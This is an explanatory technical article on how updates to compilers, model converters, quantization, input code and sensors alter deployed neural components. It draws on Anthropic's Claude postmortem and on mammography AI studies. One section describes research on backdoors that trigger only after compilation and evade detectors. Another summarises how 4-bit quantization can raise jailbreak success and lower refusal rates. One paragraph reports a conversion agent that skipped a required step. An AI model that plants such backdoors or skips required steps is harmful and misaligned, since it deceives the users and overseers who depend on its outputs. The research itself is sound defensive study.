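A component may stay on one processor for years while the software around it changes every few months. Engineers cannot refuse every update, because some close security holes. A well-documented case of an update going wrong comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models.

### A workaround that hid a second bug

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why some of Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic had tested these models but had not formally proved them safe, so the faults put only test results in doubt. A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as a Thai word in an English answer. The third fault came from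 a compiler setting and took the longest to understand.

To choose the next token, Claude computes a probability for every candidate. It keeps only the most likely candidates, whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.99, and draws one of them at random. Finding the most likely candidates requires sorting the probabilities, which are spread across several chips.

Claude computed token probabilities in bfloat16. The TPU's vector processor works in float32, so XLA, the compiler that translates the model into TPU instructions, can speed up the program by converting some operations to float32. The setting that allows this, `xla_allow_excess_precision`, is on by default. Some operations therefore ran in float32 and others in bfloat16, and they could give different results for which token was most likely. Sometimes the most likely token then disappeared from the list of candidates.

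Extra precision in one operation can cause a program to discard the most probable token, as a simplified example shows. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4005. Bfloat16 numbers in this range are about 0.002 apart, so both probabilities round to 0.4004. If one operation finds the maximum in float32, it gets 0.4012. If the next operation keeps only tokens whose bfloat16 value reaches that maximum, it discards both. The program would have worked if it had used either format throughout.

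Anthropic noticed the missing token in December 2024, in cases where the temperature (the randomness setting) was zero, which should make the model always pick the most likely token. Its engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the compiler setting, which was working as intended, and rewrote the code that chooses tokens. They removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. The new version went live on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates).

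The workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler. Claude's code used an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most likely tokens and is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely of them. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. The bug's appearance also depended on which operations ran before and after approximate top-k and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

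The engineers confirmed the bug on the model Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. They did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching problems. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed it

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks, and new versions went to a small "canary" group first. The evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When it does, a benchmark that scores only the final answer will count it as correct.

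The evaluations were also noisy. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model that answers 80% correctly has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A fault that spoils one answer in 200 lowers its score by about 0.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise. A safety evaluation of the same size has the same limitation. A small trial release can also miss a fault that depends on batch size, because light traffic may never produce the batches that trigger it.

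User complaints were the better signal but were hard to interpret. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, and the three faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy controls limited which conversations the engineers could read, and they had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular updates.

Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation after finding that it was no longer prohibitively slow, and moved some other operations to float32. It developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. The repair changed the deployed network again. Tokens near the probability threshold may now be included or excluded differently,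 and Anthropic warns that in rare cases users may benefit from adjusting the threshold.

Anthropic's engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the top-k bug on a TPU and gave correct results on a CPU. Comparing its TPU and CPU results for many batch sizes would, in principle, have been a more direct test, because it checks the faulty operation before the rest of the model can compensate for the error. The case also suggests that engineers who want to remove a workaround should first run the new code with and without it on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the workaround still has an effect, and they need to find out what it is.

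### How compilers fuse and reorder operations

A deep-learning compiler turns a network into a program for a particular chip. It first rearranges the network's operations, often fusing neighboring ones so that the chip reads and writes memory less. It then generates machine code, which may process several numbers at once and so change the order of additions.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates fusion with a tiny network that computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0. The compiler calculates the constants in advance and leaves 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, but in float32, 0.3 − 0.1 comes out as 0.20000002. If the compiler stores that value as the new constant, the original network gives 0.40000001 for x = 2 and the fused one gives 0.40000004.

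Researchers compiled three image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, each for an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU, and ran 100 test images through every version. Compilation changed the outputs by less than one millionth in all 18 combinations of classifier, compiler and processor, but it did not change any predicted class.

Chen and colleagues distinguish *semantic equivalence*, where the compiled model gives the same scores for every possible input, from *decision equivalence*, where it gives the same class for every input. Their test covered only 100 images, so it could establish neither. They call agreement on a finite sample *observable* decision equivalence, which is all that a comparison on stored images can show.

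### Models that misbehave only after compilation

An attacker can exploit inputs that the sample doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues built image classifiers with a hidden behavior that depends on the tiny rounding differences introduced by compilation. A small trigger pattern in one corner of an image doesn't change the model's answer before compilation, but after an official, unmodified compiler has processed the model, the same pattern makes it choose the attacker's class.

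They tested six image classifiers with the same three compilers, on CPU and GPU. The trigger produced the attacker's class about as often as chance before compilation, and for 96.6% to 100% of the test images afterwards. The compiled and uncompiled models agreed on more than 99.9% of images without the trigger, so comparing them on ordinary test images would not have raised suspicion. Four backdoor detectors rated the uncompiled models much like clean ones. The attack also worked with two other compilers and with two text models.

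The attacker can target one environment. In one test, the trigger worked on 99.8% of images when PyTorch's compiler had built the model for a GPU, but only at chance level in five other combinations of compiler and hardware.

The researchers also examined 100 models that nobody had manipulated, all among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, a public model library. They used a search program to create images where the two best scores were almost equal, and then looked for the group of pixels responsible. In 31 models they found a group that made the compiled and original versions disagree at least 80% of the time, even with random values in the other pixels. The search targets near-ties, so the figure does not mean that 31% of models fail in normal use.

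No defense they considered is complete. Further training cut the trigger's success rate to 24%, 18% and 5% in three models, compared with about 10%, 10% and 1% for guessing. It worked better against processor-triggered backdoors, which a few training steps almost eliminated. Existing tools for verifying compilers check for logical errors, which do not include rounding differences. A buyer can at least test the compiled program, rather than the original model, on the device. However, compiled programs often lack the functions for calculating gradients, so detectors that need gradients will not run.

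### Converting a network between frameworks

Conversion tools can translate a network incorrectly. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examines 200 resolved failure reports about tools that convert PyTorch and TensorFlow models to ONNX. The tool crashed in 56% of them and produced a model that looked valid but computed something different in 33%. These are shares of reported failures and do not show how often conversion goes wrong.

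In conversion tests by Jajal and colleagues, the outputs were wrong for 20 of 1,605 real models (1%) and 320 of 3,544 randomly generated ones (9%). They counted an output as wrong if it differed from the original model's output by 10⁻⁷ or more. For numbers above 1, that threshold is smaller than the gap between neighboring float32 values, so some of the differences may be due to rounding. The faulty models tended to share sequences of operators, and no single operator explained the errors, so testing each operator separately may miss the problem.

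More recent results for common models are reassuring, as long as the network stays in float32. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT, then compared every decision with the PyTorch original's on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. None of the 34 strict float32 conversions changed a decision, and neither did moving from PyTorch 2.11 to 2.14. For an image classifier, zero changes in 7,854 images means the true rate of changed decisions is below 0.04% with 95% confidence.

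With TensorRT's default settings, which allow TF32, each image classifier changed between one and nine decisions. Float16 changed up to 0.33% of decisions. Even in strict float32, the models' raw scores moved by as much as 0.0045. This changed no decisions on these images, but a proof's rounding allowance has to cover it.

Some conversions failed outright. Rane encountered five defects while following the tools' instructions, and two of them appeared only when the device software loaded the finished file. Applications can also misread the output of LiteRT's 8-bit models, which return integers that the application must scale. If it reads them directly as scores, it gets the wrong numbers without an error message.

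AI agents now carry out conversions too. *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026) describes an agent that wrongly concluded the hardware did not support float16, switched to float32, and switched back after checking again. It also skipped a step its instructions required. Because an agent may not have followed its instructions, engineers should fill in the assumption record from the finished file and the build log.

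Fewer conversion steps leave fewer places for such errors. Valot and colleagues point out that varied or repeated translations cause compatibility and replication problems. For aircraft, they instead generate C or C++ code from a single description of the model, which fits established aviation software guidance.

### Conversion to 8-bit integers

Converting a model to integers changes far more of its decisions than converting it while keeping it in float32. The table gives some of Rane's results for 8-bit versions built with each tool's documented method.

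| Model | Converter | Decisions changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 |
| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |
| MobileNetV3 | ExecuTorch | 10.19% | −2.57 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ExecuTorch | 16.97% | −9.33 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 |

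An accuracy test would catch the failures in the last rows. It would miss the changes in the ONNX Runtime version of ResNet-50, which corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and introduced 114 new ones, a net increase of only 12. About a hundred more images moved from one wrong class to another. If some mistakes are more dangerous than others, such as missing a pedestrian, engineers have to check these changes individually.

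Repeating the conversion to integers with different sample inputs can produce a different component, because the tool runs those inputs through the network to choose the scale for its integers. When Rane converted ResNet-50 twice with ONNX Runtime, using different sets of 256 sample images, the two versions classified 3.44% of the test images differently, nearly as often as either differed from the original. The assumption record should identify the sample images as well as the tool's version.

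Rane also found a check that needs little computation. It uses the 200 inputs, out of 2,000 training inputs, to which the original model gave the smallest margins. If any of these changes class, the conversion needs a closer look. The check flagged all 46 versions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full test set, and none of the 35 that changed nothing. A random set of 200 inputs missed some. The low-margin inputs worked better because they are the most likely to change class. LiteRT's ResNet-50 changed 51 of them, compared with 10 of the random ones.

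### Whether refusals survive quantization

Chat models on phones and laptops are usually *quantized* to 4 bits, meaning a tool has rounded each weight to one of sixteen values. Developers typically test these models for safety by measuring how often they refuse harmful requests, but often run that test only on the original, unquantized model.

Studies from 2025 differ on how much quantization matters. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists rated answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 1,067 risky questions. They judged 7.4% of answers unsafe at 16 bits, 7.8% at 4 bits using the QUIK method, and 13.5% at 2 bits using QUIP#. But the safest method for one model can be the worst for another. For Mistral-7B, QUIK was the least safe of three 4-bit methods, according to an AI judge.

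*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects. With a high randomness setting, attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded 29.8% of the time before quantization and 42.4% after conversion to 4 bits with the popular method AWQ. At 8 bits the figure was 39.1%. Usefulness scores fell only slightly. Some other methods train the model on example conversations during conversion, and their results depended heavily on the examples chosen. With one of these methods, attacks succeeded 18.5% of the time after training on ten harmless examples and 77.4% after training on ten harmful ones.

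A quantized model can maintain its answer quality yet refuse fewer requests. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of these nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, another common 4-bit method. All nine results held after a second AI judge relabeled a sample of answers.

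A model's abilities can also change by different amounts. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports tests of Qwen3-4B with 300 prompts each. In a 4-bit version, compliance with deceptive requests rose from 43% to 54%, and success on ordinary users' requests fell from 66% to 58%. The score for following explicit instructions changed by only one point, so testing that ability alone would not have revealed the other changes.

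Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers an explanation for these conflicting results. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) in its original form and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B, in contrast, produced harmful content more often at 4 bits in a different test. When given the first words of a compliant reply, it continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

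Kaya then copied the two affected models and either shuffled the rounding errors in their weights or replaced them with random noise of the same size. On average, these copies behaved like the originals. With the real rounding errors, the change in refusals grew roughly in proportion to the errors' size, and its estimated direction reversed when Kaya reversed their signs. The change therefore depends on the particular errors in a build, and two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently. The widely used Q4_K_M format did not shift refusals in either model.

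Quality measurements may miss such an effect. When errors were half the normal size, Kaya's Llama model assigned almost the same probabilities to reference text as before, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points.

An 8-bit version is the safer choice if memory allows. Kaya found no significant shift in any 8-bit build, and Kadadekar's moved by less than three points, but the attack results for AWQ show that this is no guarantee. Whatever the format, developers should run the refusal test on the exact file they ship and compare the overall rate with the original's. Individual answers are less informative because the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts changed in Kaya's 8-bit builds without any significant change in the rate.

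### Decoding, resizing, color conversion and cropping

Updates can also change the code that prepares the inputs, and each step of it leaves room for two programs to differ.

A JPEG file describes each 8 × 8 block of an image as a mixture of cosine patterns. The decoder adds up these patterns and rounds the results to whole numbers, so a slightly different approximation of the cosine can change a pixel by one step. Resizing code calculates each new pixel from neighboring old ones, and methods differ in how many they use and how they weight them.

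Color conversion is necessary because video hardware often separates brightness from color. The NV12 format stores a brightness value for every pixel but only one pair of color values for each 2 × 2 block. Converting the image back to red, green and blue cannot fully restore the color at sharp edges.

A library update can shift a whole cropped image by one pixel. To cut the middle 224 columns out of an image 341 columns wide, a program would have to skip the first 58.5 columns. One version of the library might round this number down and the next might round it up.

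*SysNoise* measured the first three effects by training more than 20 vision models on images prepared with Nvidia's DALI library, then changing one preparation step at a time. It tested four decoders, 11 resizing methods from two libraries, and a conversion to the video color format and back. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the classifiers lost.

| Model | Decoder | Resizing: average (worst) | Color conversion |
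|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet, for microcontrollers | 0.41 | 4.02 (9.31) | 0.20 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.39 | 1.48 (2.43) | 0.07 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.29 | 0.45 (0.93) | 0.17 |
| ViT-Base | 0.61 | 0.43 (0.74) | 0.93 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.18 | 0.42 (1.76) | 1.21 |

Resizing degraded small models the most, which matters because cheap devices run small models. The last two models in the table are transformers, which were more sensitive to color conversion than the others. The effects also depended on the type of task. Changing the decoder barely affected an object detector, but the worst resizing method lowered its detection score of 37.36 by 3.15 points.

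These figures date from 2023 and compare different libraries, so they do not show the effect of updating a single library. The benchmark also did not measure cropping separately. The resizing errors in the 2026 ultrasound study show that the problem persists. Rane's reassuring float32 results do not address it, because Rane prepared each input once and gave every converted model identical numbers.

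Training can make a model less sensitive to the resizing method. In *SysNoise*, a ResNet-50 trained with one method scored 76.6% with that method but only 72.1% with the least favorable alternative. When trained with a randomly chosen method at each step, the model scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with all six methods tested. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately disturbed images, made it more sensitive to the decoder and the resizing method. Engineers need to do either kind of training before they verify the component, as with fine-tuning against backdoors.

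### Why a proof about the network does not cover its input code

Let g be the code that turns an image file into an array of numbers, and let f be the network. The component computes f(g(file)), but a robustness certificate covers only f. If an update replaces g with g′, the certificate applies to the new array only if the distance between g′(file) and g(file) is less than the certified distance ε.

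This condition is hard to meet. The hypothetical factory classifier reads 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and its proof covers a distance of 0.1. If a new decoder changes only 651 of these numbers by 1/255 each, the image moves by √651 / 255, which is slightly more than 0.1. In a picture with a single vertical edge between black and white, a cropping error that shifts the image by one column changes 672 numbers from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which moves the image by √672, or about 25.9.

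If the new array is still inside the certified region, part of the guarantee still holds. An image that has moved by 0.03 is still certified for the remaining 0.07. Engineers can calculate this remainder for all 400 reference images in the factory example without running the verifier again.

Proofs that cover whole ranges of inputs also don't detect errors in the code that prepares those inputs. If an update to ACAS Xu's input code reversed the sign of the angle to the other aircraft, the values would still lie within the proved ranges and the proof would still be correct, but the network would give advice for an aircraft on the wrong side.

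Engineers can include some of the input-processing code in the proof. Resizing to a fixed size with a method such as bilinear interpolation is a weighted sum of pixels, and so is the usual color conversion, so both can become the first layers of the network that the verifier analyzes. Engineers must also account for any rounding to whole pixel values between the steps. Decoding a compressed file is much harder to express as network layers and will normally stay outside the proof.

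Engineers can check the code that remains outside by using the stored-file comparison from the assumption record. If the old and new arrays are bit-identical for a varied set of files, the update has probably not affected the component's inputs. If they differ, the engineers need to repeat the accuracy tests from the original camera files, because saved arrays would bypass the code that changed.

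## Replacing or updating the sensor

Replaying stored camera files is a good way to test a changed decoder or resizing library, but it cannot test a changed sensor, because the files contain the old sensor's output. Engineers need recordings from the changed sensor with known correct answers, and those take time to collect.

The clearest case comes from breast screening, where a hospital service upgraded the software on its X-ray machines and left the AI system alone.

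### A mammography upgrade in Scotland

Researchers ran a commercial AI system called Mia on 55,916 screens from the breast-screening service in Grampian, Scotland, dating from April 2016 to March 2019. Human readers had already assessed the women, so Mia's output did not affect their care. Mia reads four X-ray images per woman, computes a score between 0 and 1, and recommends recall if the score reaches the decision threshold. All five of the region's X-ray machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions. The vendor had calibrated Mia on several machines, including an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

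With the vendor's standard threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the human readers had recalled 5.0%. The vendor used part of the data to calculate a threshold for this site, 0.2938, which revealed that Mia's recall rate on four of the machines had jumped on a certain date and stayed high. The image headers, where a machine records its settings, linked the jumps to an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

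| | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader, monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First human reader, sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader, specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The human readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled) and specificity (the share of healthy women they did not recall) did not get worse.

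The upgrade is a convincing explanation for the jump. Mia's software stayed the same throughout, and the four machines received the upgrade at different times. A change in the women being screened would not have followed those dates machine by machine.

Later accounts of the case differ on the details. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) attributes the jump to version 1.10.0.412 and puts it at about fourfold, whereas the Scottish figures show roughly a threefold rise between 1.7 and 1.8. The audit also describes the cause as a change in sharpness that the human eye could hardly see. Specialists disagree about which version caused the best-known failure of this kind, so an assumption record should contain the full version string, copied from the image header.

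The vendor then calculated a separate threshold for each version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. Only 66 of the 450 cancers dated from after the upgrade, so the researchers supplied 35 more cases to make the second threshold less sensitive to chance. On the 45,444 screens in the test set, the new thresholds reduced Mia's recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%.

After the correction, Mia recalled 16,033 fewer women than with the standard threshold, but it flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that the service had found, down from 298. The first human reader had caught 261 of the 303 while recalling only 5.4% of the women.

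### Why the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

Mia's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.95 in this study. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The AUC does not depend on the decision threshold.

Suppose the upgrade changes every score s to h(s), where h is an increasing function. The order of the women, and therefore the AUC, stays the same. But if the clinic keeps its threshold t, it now recalls everyone with h(s) ≥ t. When h(t) > t, this is the same as lowering the old threshold, and the clinic has to raise the threshold to h(t) to restore the old behavior.

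Here is an invented example with six women and a threshold of 0.30, in which the upgrade adds 0.12 to every score.

| Woman | Score before | Recalled? | Score after | Recalled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.05 | No | 0.17 | No |
| Healthy | 0.10 | No | 0.22 | No |
| Healthy | 0.20 | No | 0.32 | Yes |
| Healthy | 0.25 | No | 0.37 | Yes |
| Cancer | 0.35 | Yes | 0.47 | Yes |
| Cancer | 0.60 | Yes | 0.72 | Yes |

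The AUC is 1 both times, but the clinic recalls four women instead of two. A threshold of 0.42 would bring recalls back to two. In Grampian, the two new thresholds suggest that images that scored about 0.27 under the old software would have scored about 0.43 under the new one.

In a real screening population, the effect on recalls is much larger than on detected cancers. Only about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer that the service detected, so almost everyone near the threshold is healthy, and a modest shift moves many healthy women across it.

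The AUC of 0.95 does not prove that Mia ranks women as well after the upgrade as it did before. The researchers calculated it for all the screens together, and only 18% were from after the upgrade, so it mostly reflects the old software's performance. Pooling can also make the ranking look slightly worse than it is. If the six women above attend before the upgrade and six identical women attend after it, one healthy woman (0.37, after) outscores one woman with cancer (0.35, before). The pooled AUC is then 31/32, or 0.97, although the ranking is perfect within each version. Engineers should therefore calculate the AUC separately for each sensor and software version.

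*Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* evaluates another mammography product on two makes of machine. The AUCs were 0.93 and 0.92, a difference that chance could easily explain. But at the same threshold, the system caught 90.1% of the cancers on one make and 81.8% on the other.

### Scanner changes in more recent studies

The Scottish screening exams are now seven to ten years old, and both the machines and the AI products have changed since, but thresholds still fail to carry over from one machine to another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 women from five UK screening services. The AI recalled 6.3% of women imaged on the older Hologic Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions.

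The researchers then ran the AI in the background at 12 London sites, with thresholds based on images from about 2016. After two weeks, its recall rates in the two services were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers adjusted the thresholds, aiming for a rate no more than two percentage points above the human rate. One service met that target, with 6.7% for the AI and 4.7% for the human readers, but the other remained at 10% and 4.7%. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the AI's ranking was as accurate as before.

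New machines were only part of the reason. Kelly and colleagues point out that human readers had also become more selective since 2016 and that the mix of cases had changed. An eight-year-old threshold can be wrong for several reasons at once, and the recall rate alone is not enough to distinguish them.

When the Grampian service used Mia on live patients in 2023, it instead paused all hardware and software changes to its machines for the duration of the study, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). But the machines' software may have changed again before the study began. Time and governance constraints prevented the recalibration the vendor recommended, so the researchers used thresholds from the earlier data. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% before. A software change could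 explain this small difference, but so could ordinary variation or a newer version of Mia. Pausing changes works for a few months, but a hospital cannot refuse upgrades for the life of an AI product.

The strongest evidence against a general problem concerns the same product. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) covers 275,900 screens on four makes of machine. Its authors include staff of Mia's vendor, but an outside research organization checked the main results. Mia performed very consistently across the three UK centers, each of which used a different make. It caught 76.9% to 79.9% of the cancers, and its specificity was 89.2% to 89.9%.

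Hologic was one of those makes, yet at its standard threshold Mia recalled nearly half of all women screened on Grampian's Hologic machines. Good results on one model therefore do not guarantee good results on another from the same manufacturer. When a vendor says a product works with a certain make, the buyer should ask which models and software versions the vendor tested.

### When a new threshold is not enough

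Sometimes the new sensor makes the ranking itself worse. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI, a commercial system that scores images from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening program that used three types of machine. They first chose the single threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity across all the machines, which was 23, and then used the same criterion to choose a threshold for each type.

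| Machine | Women flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at 23 | Own threshold | Women flagged | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Inspiration | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 37 | 12.9% | 65 of 74 |
| GE Pristina | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 30 | 17.2% | 19 of 21 |
| Philips MicroDose L50 | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 16 | 8.4% | 27 of 35 |

For the Siemens and GE machines, separate thresholds remove many unnecessary flags and lose only two cancers. On the Philips machine, the AI still missed 8 of 35 cancers with its own threshold, while human readers working without AI had missed only two. With so few cancers, the true share that the AI detects on that machine could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The results may also overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same images they used to measure it.

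This failure is harder to notice than the Scottish one. A clinic that suddenly recalls three times as many women will investigate, but on the Philips machine the AI flagged very few women, which looks like good performance unless someone counts the missed cancers.

The likely cause is the training data. The only evidence for this is that an executive of the vendor, iCAD, told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. iCAD has not published the details. It had nevertheless licensed the product for all three machines in the study.

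Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, trained models to recognize dense breast tissue using images from a single manufacturer or an equal mixture of three. A model trained on Hologic images had an AUC of 0.98 on other Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images. An AUC of 0.56 is barely better than guessing, so no threshold could make the model useful on GE images. Five more models, each trained on a different set of Hologic images, all scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on Hologic test images, which rules out an unlucky training run.

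Hickman and colleagues could not tell whether the detectors or the image processing caused the difference. The detectors differ in pixel width, which is 100 micrometers for GE and 70 for Hologic and Siemens. The model trained on the mixture did best overall. Estimating density is a different task from finding cancer, and the images date from 2012 to 2015, so the exact figures will not apply to current products.

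An upgrade that improves measurements can also harm a model. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software*, studied an ultrasound technique that measures the stiffness of a breast lump by the speed of a wave passing through it. New software extended the range of speeds the machine could measure. When a physician measured the same 385 patients with both versions, the average first measurement rose from 2.95 meters per second with the old software to 4.80 with the new.

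Cai and colleagues had trained several models on data from the old software and applied them unchanged to both sets of measurements. The AUC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for logistic regression and from 0.872 to 0.934 for a model built from decision trees, but fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for a third model, MARS. All three used the same inputs, so an engineer could not have predicted from the description of the upgrade which models would improve, and each model needs to be tested separately.

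The remedy therefore depends on the model's AUC on the new sensor. If the AUC matches the old value, a new threshold will probably be enough. If it has dropped, the options are to retrain the model or not use it with that sensor. Measuring the AUC requires enough cases with known outcomes, and in cancer screening some outcomes take years to emerge.

### How many scanner configurations are in use

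A vendor cannot easily test every configuration in advance. Mackenzie and colleagues audited the settings of 498 mammography systems across the UK between January 2023 and February 2024. They found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. The manufacturers also let hospitals choose a processing style, and one screening center had its own style, named after the center. On Siemens machines, the radiation dose, which affects how noisy the image is, ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard setting.

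The audit also covered 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024. Between two and six software versions were in use at any one time, and one version stayed in use for ten years. The version number does not fully determine the image-processing settings. Each group of versions had up to five different combinations of values, which the machine writes into a long and mostly undocumented field of the image header. The assumption record should therefore include that whole field, because a change in it can be detected without knowing what the values mean.

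Training data tend to come from older machines than those clinics use. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* breaks down a collection of about 40,000 mammography studies by software version. More than half came from the Lorad Selenia, a model absent from the 498 systems in the audit. Versions 1.7 and 1.8 of the Selenia Dimensions software, the two in the Scottish case, each accounted for about 2%.

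Mackenzie and colleagues see raw images as a partial solution because they change less between versions than the processed images that radiologists view. However, hospitals rarely keep the raw images, so vendors train on the processed ones. Mackenzie and colleagues also warn that a hospital cannot always undo an upgrade. It is safer to upgrade one machine first and compare its scores with the others' before upgrading the rest.

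### Why a robustness certificate rarely covers a new sensor

The evidence so far concerns test results, but a robustness certificate rarely offers more protection. A sensor change alters nearly all the pixels at once, and these small changes add up to a large distance, as they do with a new decoder.

Take an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, so n = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose it is a uniform mid-grey, with every value at 0.5, and the new camera is 1% more sensitive. Every value rises by 0.005, from 0.5 to 0.505. The Euclidean distance between the two images is

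√n × 0.005 ≈ 388 × 0.005 ≈ 1.94

If the certificate covers a distance of 0.5, the new image is at almost four times that distance. The difference is little more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, so no viewer would notice it.

Changing a sensor's gain by a fraction g moves an image x by g × ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For the grey image ‖x‖ is about 194, so a certificate of 0.5 covers a change in sensitivity of at most 0.26%. The invented factory classifier has a certified distance of 0.1, which would allow about 0.05%. Camera noise alone can move an image farther than either certified distance. If the values in two photographs of the same scene, taken with the same camera, typically differ by one step out of 255, the photographs are about 1.5 apart.

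An input can leave the certified region and still get the same answer. A certificate accounts for the worst disturbance of a given size, and a uniform brightening is usually far from the worst. In the toy screening model, brightening multiplies both measurements by 1 + g. The margin of 1.0 becomes 1.0 × (1 + g), so the answer stays the same for any gain.

Engineers can use this to build a proof for the actual change. Scaling the brightness of a fixed reference image x gives (1 + g)x, which depends on a single unknown number, g. Engineers can add a layer in front of the network that takes g as input and produces the image, then use the verifier to prove that the answer holds for every g between −0.05 and 0.05. For the grey image, such a proof would cover distances up to 9.7, but only for changes in this one direction. A shift in black level would add a second unknown.

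A replacement camera rarely differs only in brightness, and the engineers would also need a formula and a range for each other property that may change, such as sharpness, noise, color response and lens distortion. The result would still cover only the reference images, so it could support a test campaign with the new camera but not replace one.

### A verified racing car and its LiDAR

Some proofs about the behavior of a whole vehicle include a model of its sensor, so they depend on the real sensor behaving like the model. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Case Study* with a small racing car that drives through hallways with right-angled turns. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, which sends out laser rays and measures the distance to whatever they hit. A neural network turns these distances into a steering command ten times per second.

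The proof combined descriptions of the network, the car's motion, and the LiDAR. If a wall is d meters away and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the LiDAR model gives a reading of d / cos φ. For a wall 1 m away, the reading is 3.86 m at 75° and 4.13 m at 76°. In this case, a one-degree uncertainty in the car's heading becomes a 27 cm uncertainty in the reading, which is one reason the verification was slow.

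The researchers used a tool called Verisig to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during the first seven seconds, which is long enough to complete a turn, for any starting position in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the hallway. The tool had to divide the strip into slices a few millimeters wide, and each slice took between 1 and 2.5 hours on average. Verisig succeeded for seven of the twelve controllers that used 21 rays. A full scan has 1,081 rays, far more than the tool could handle.

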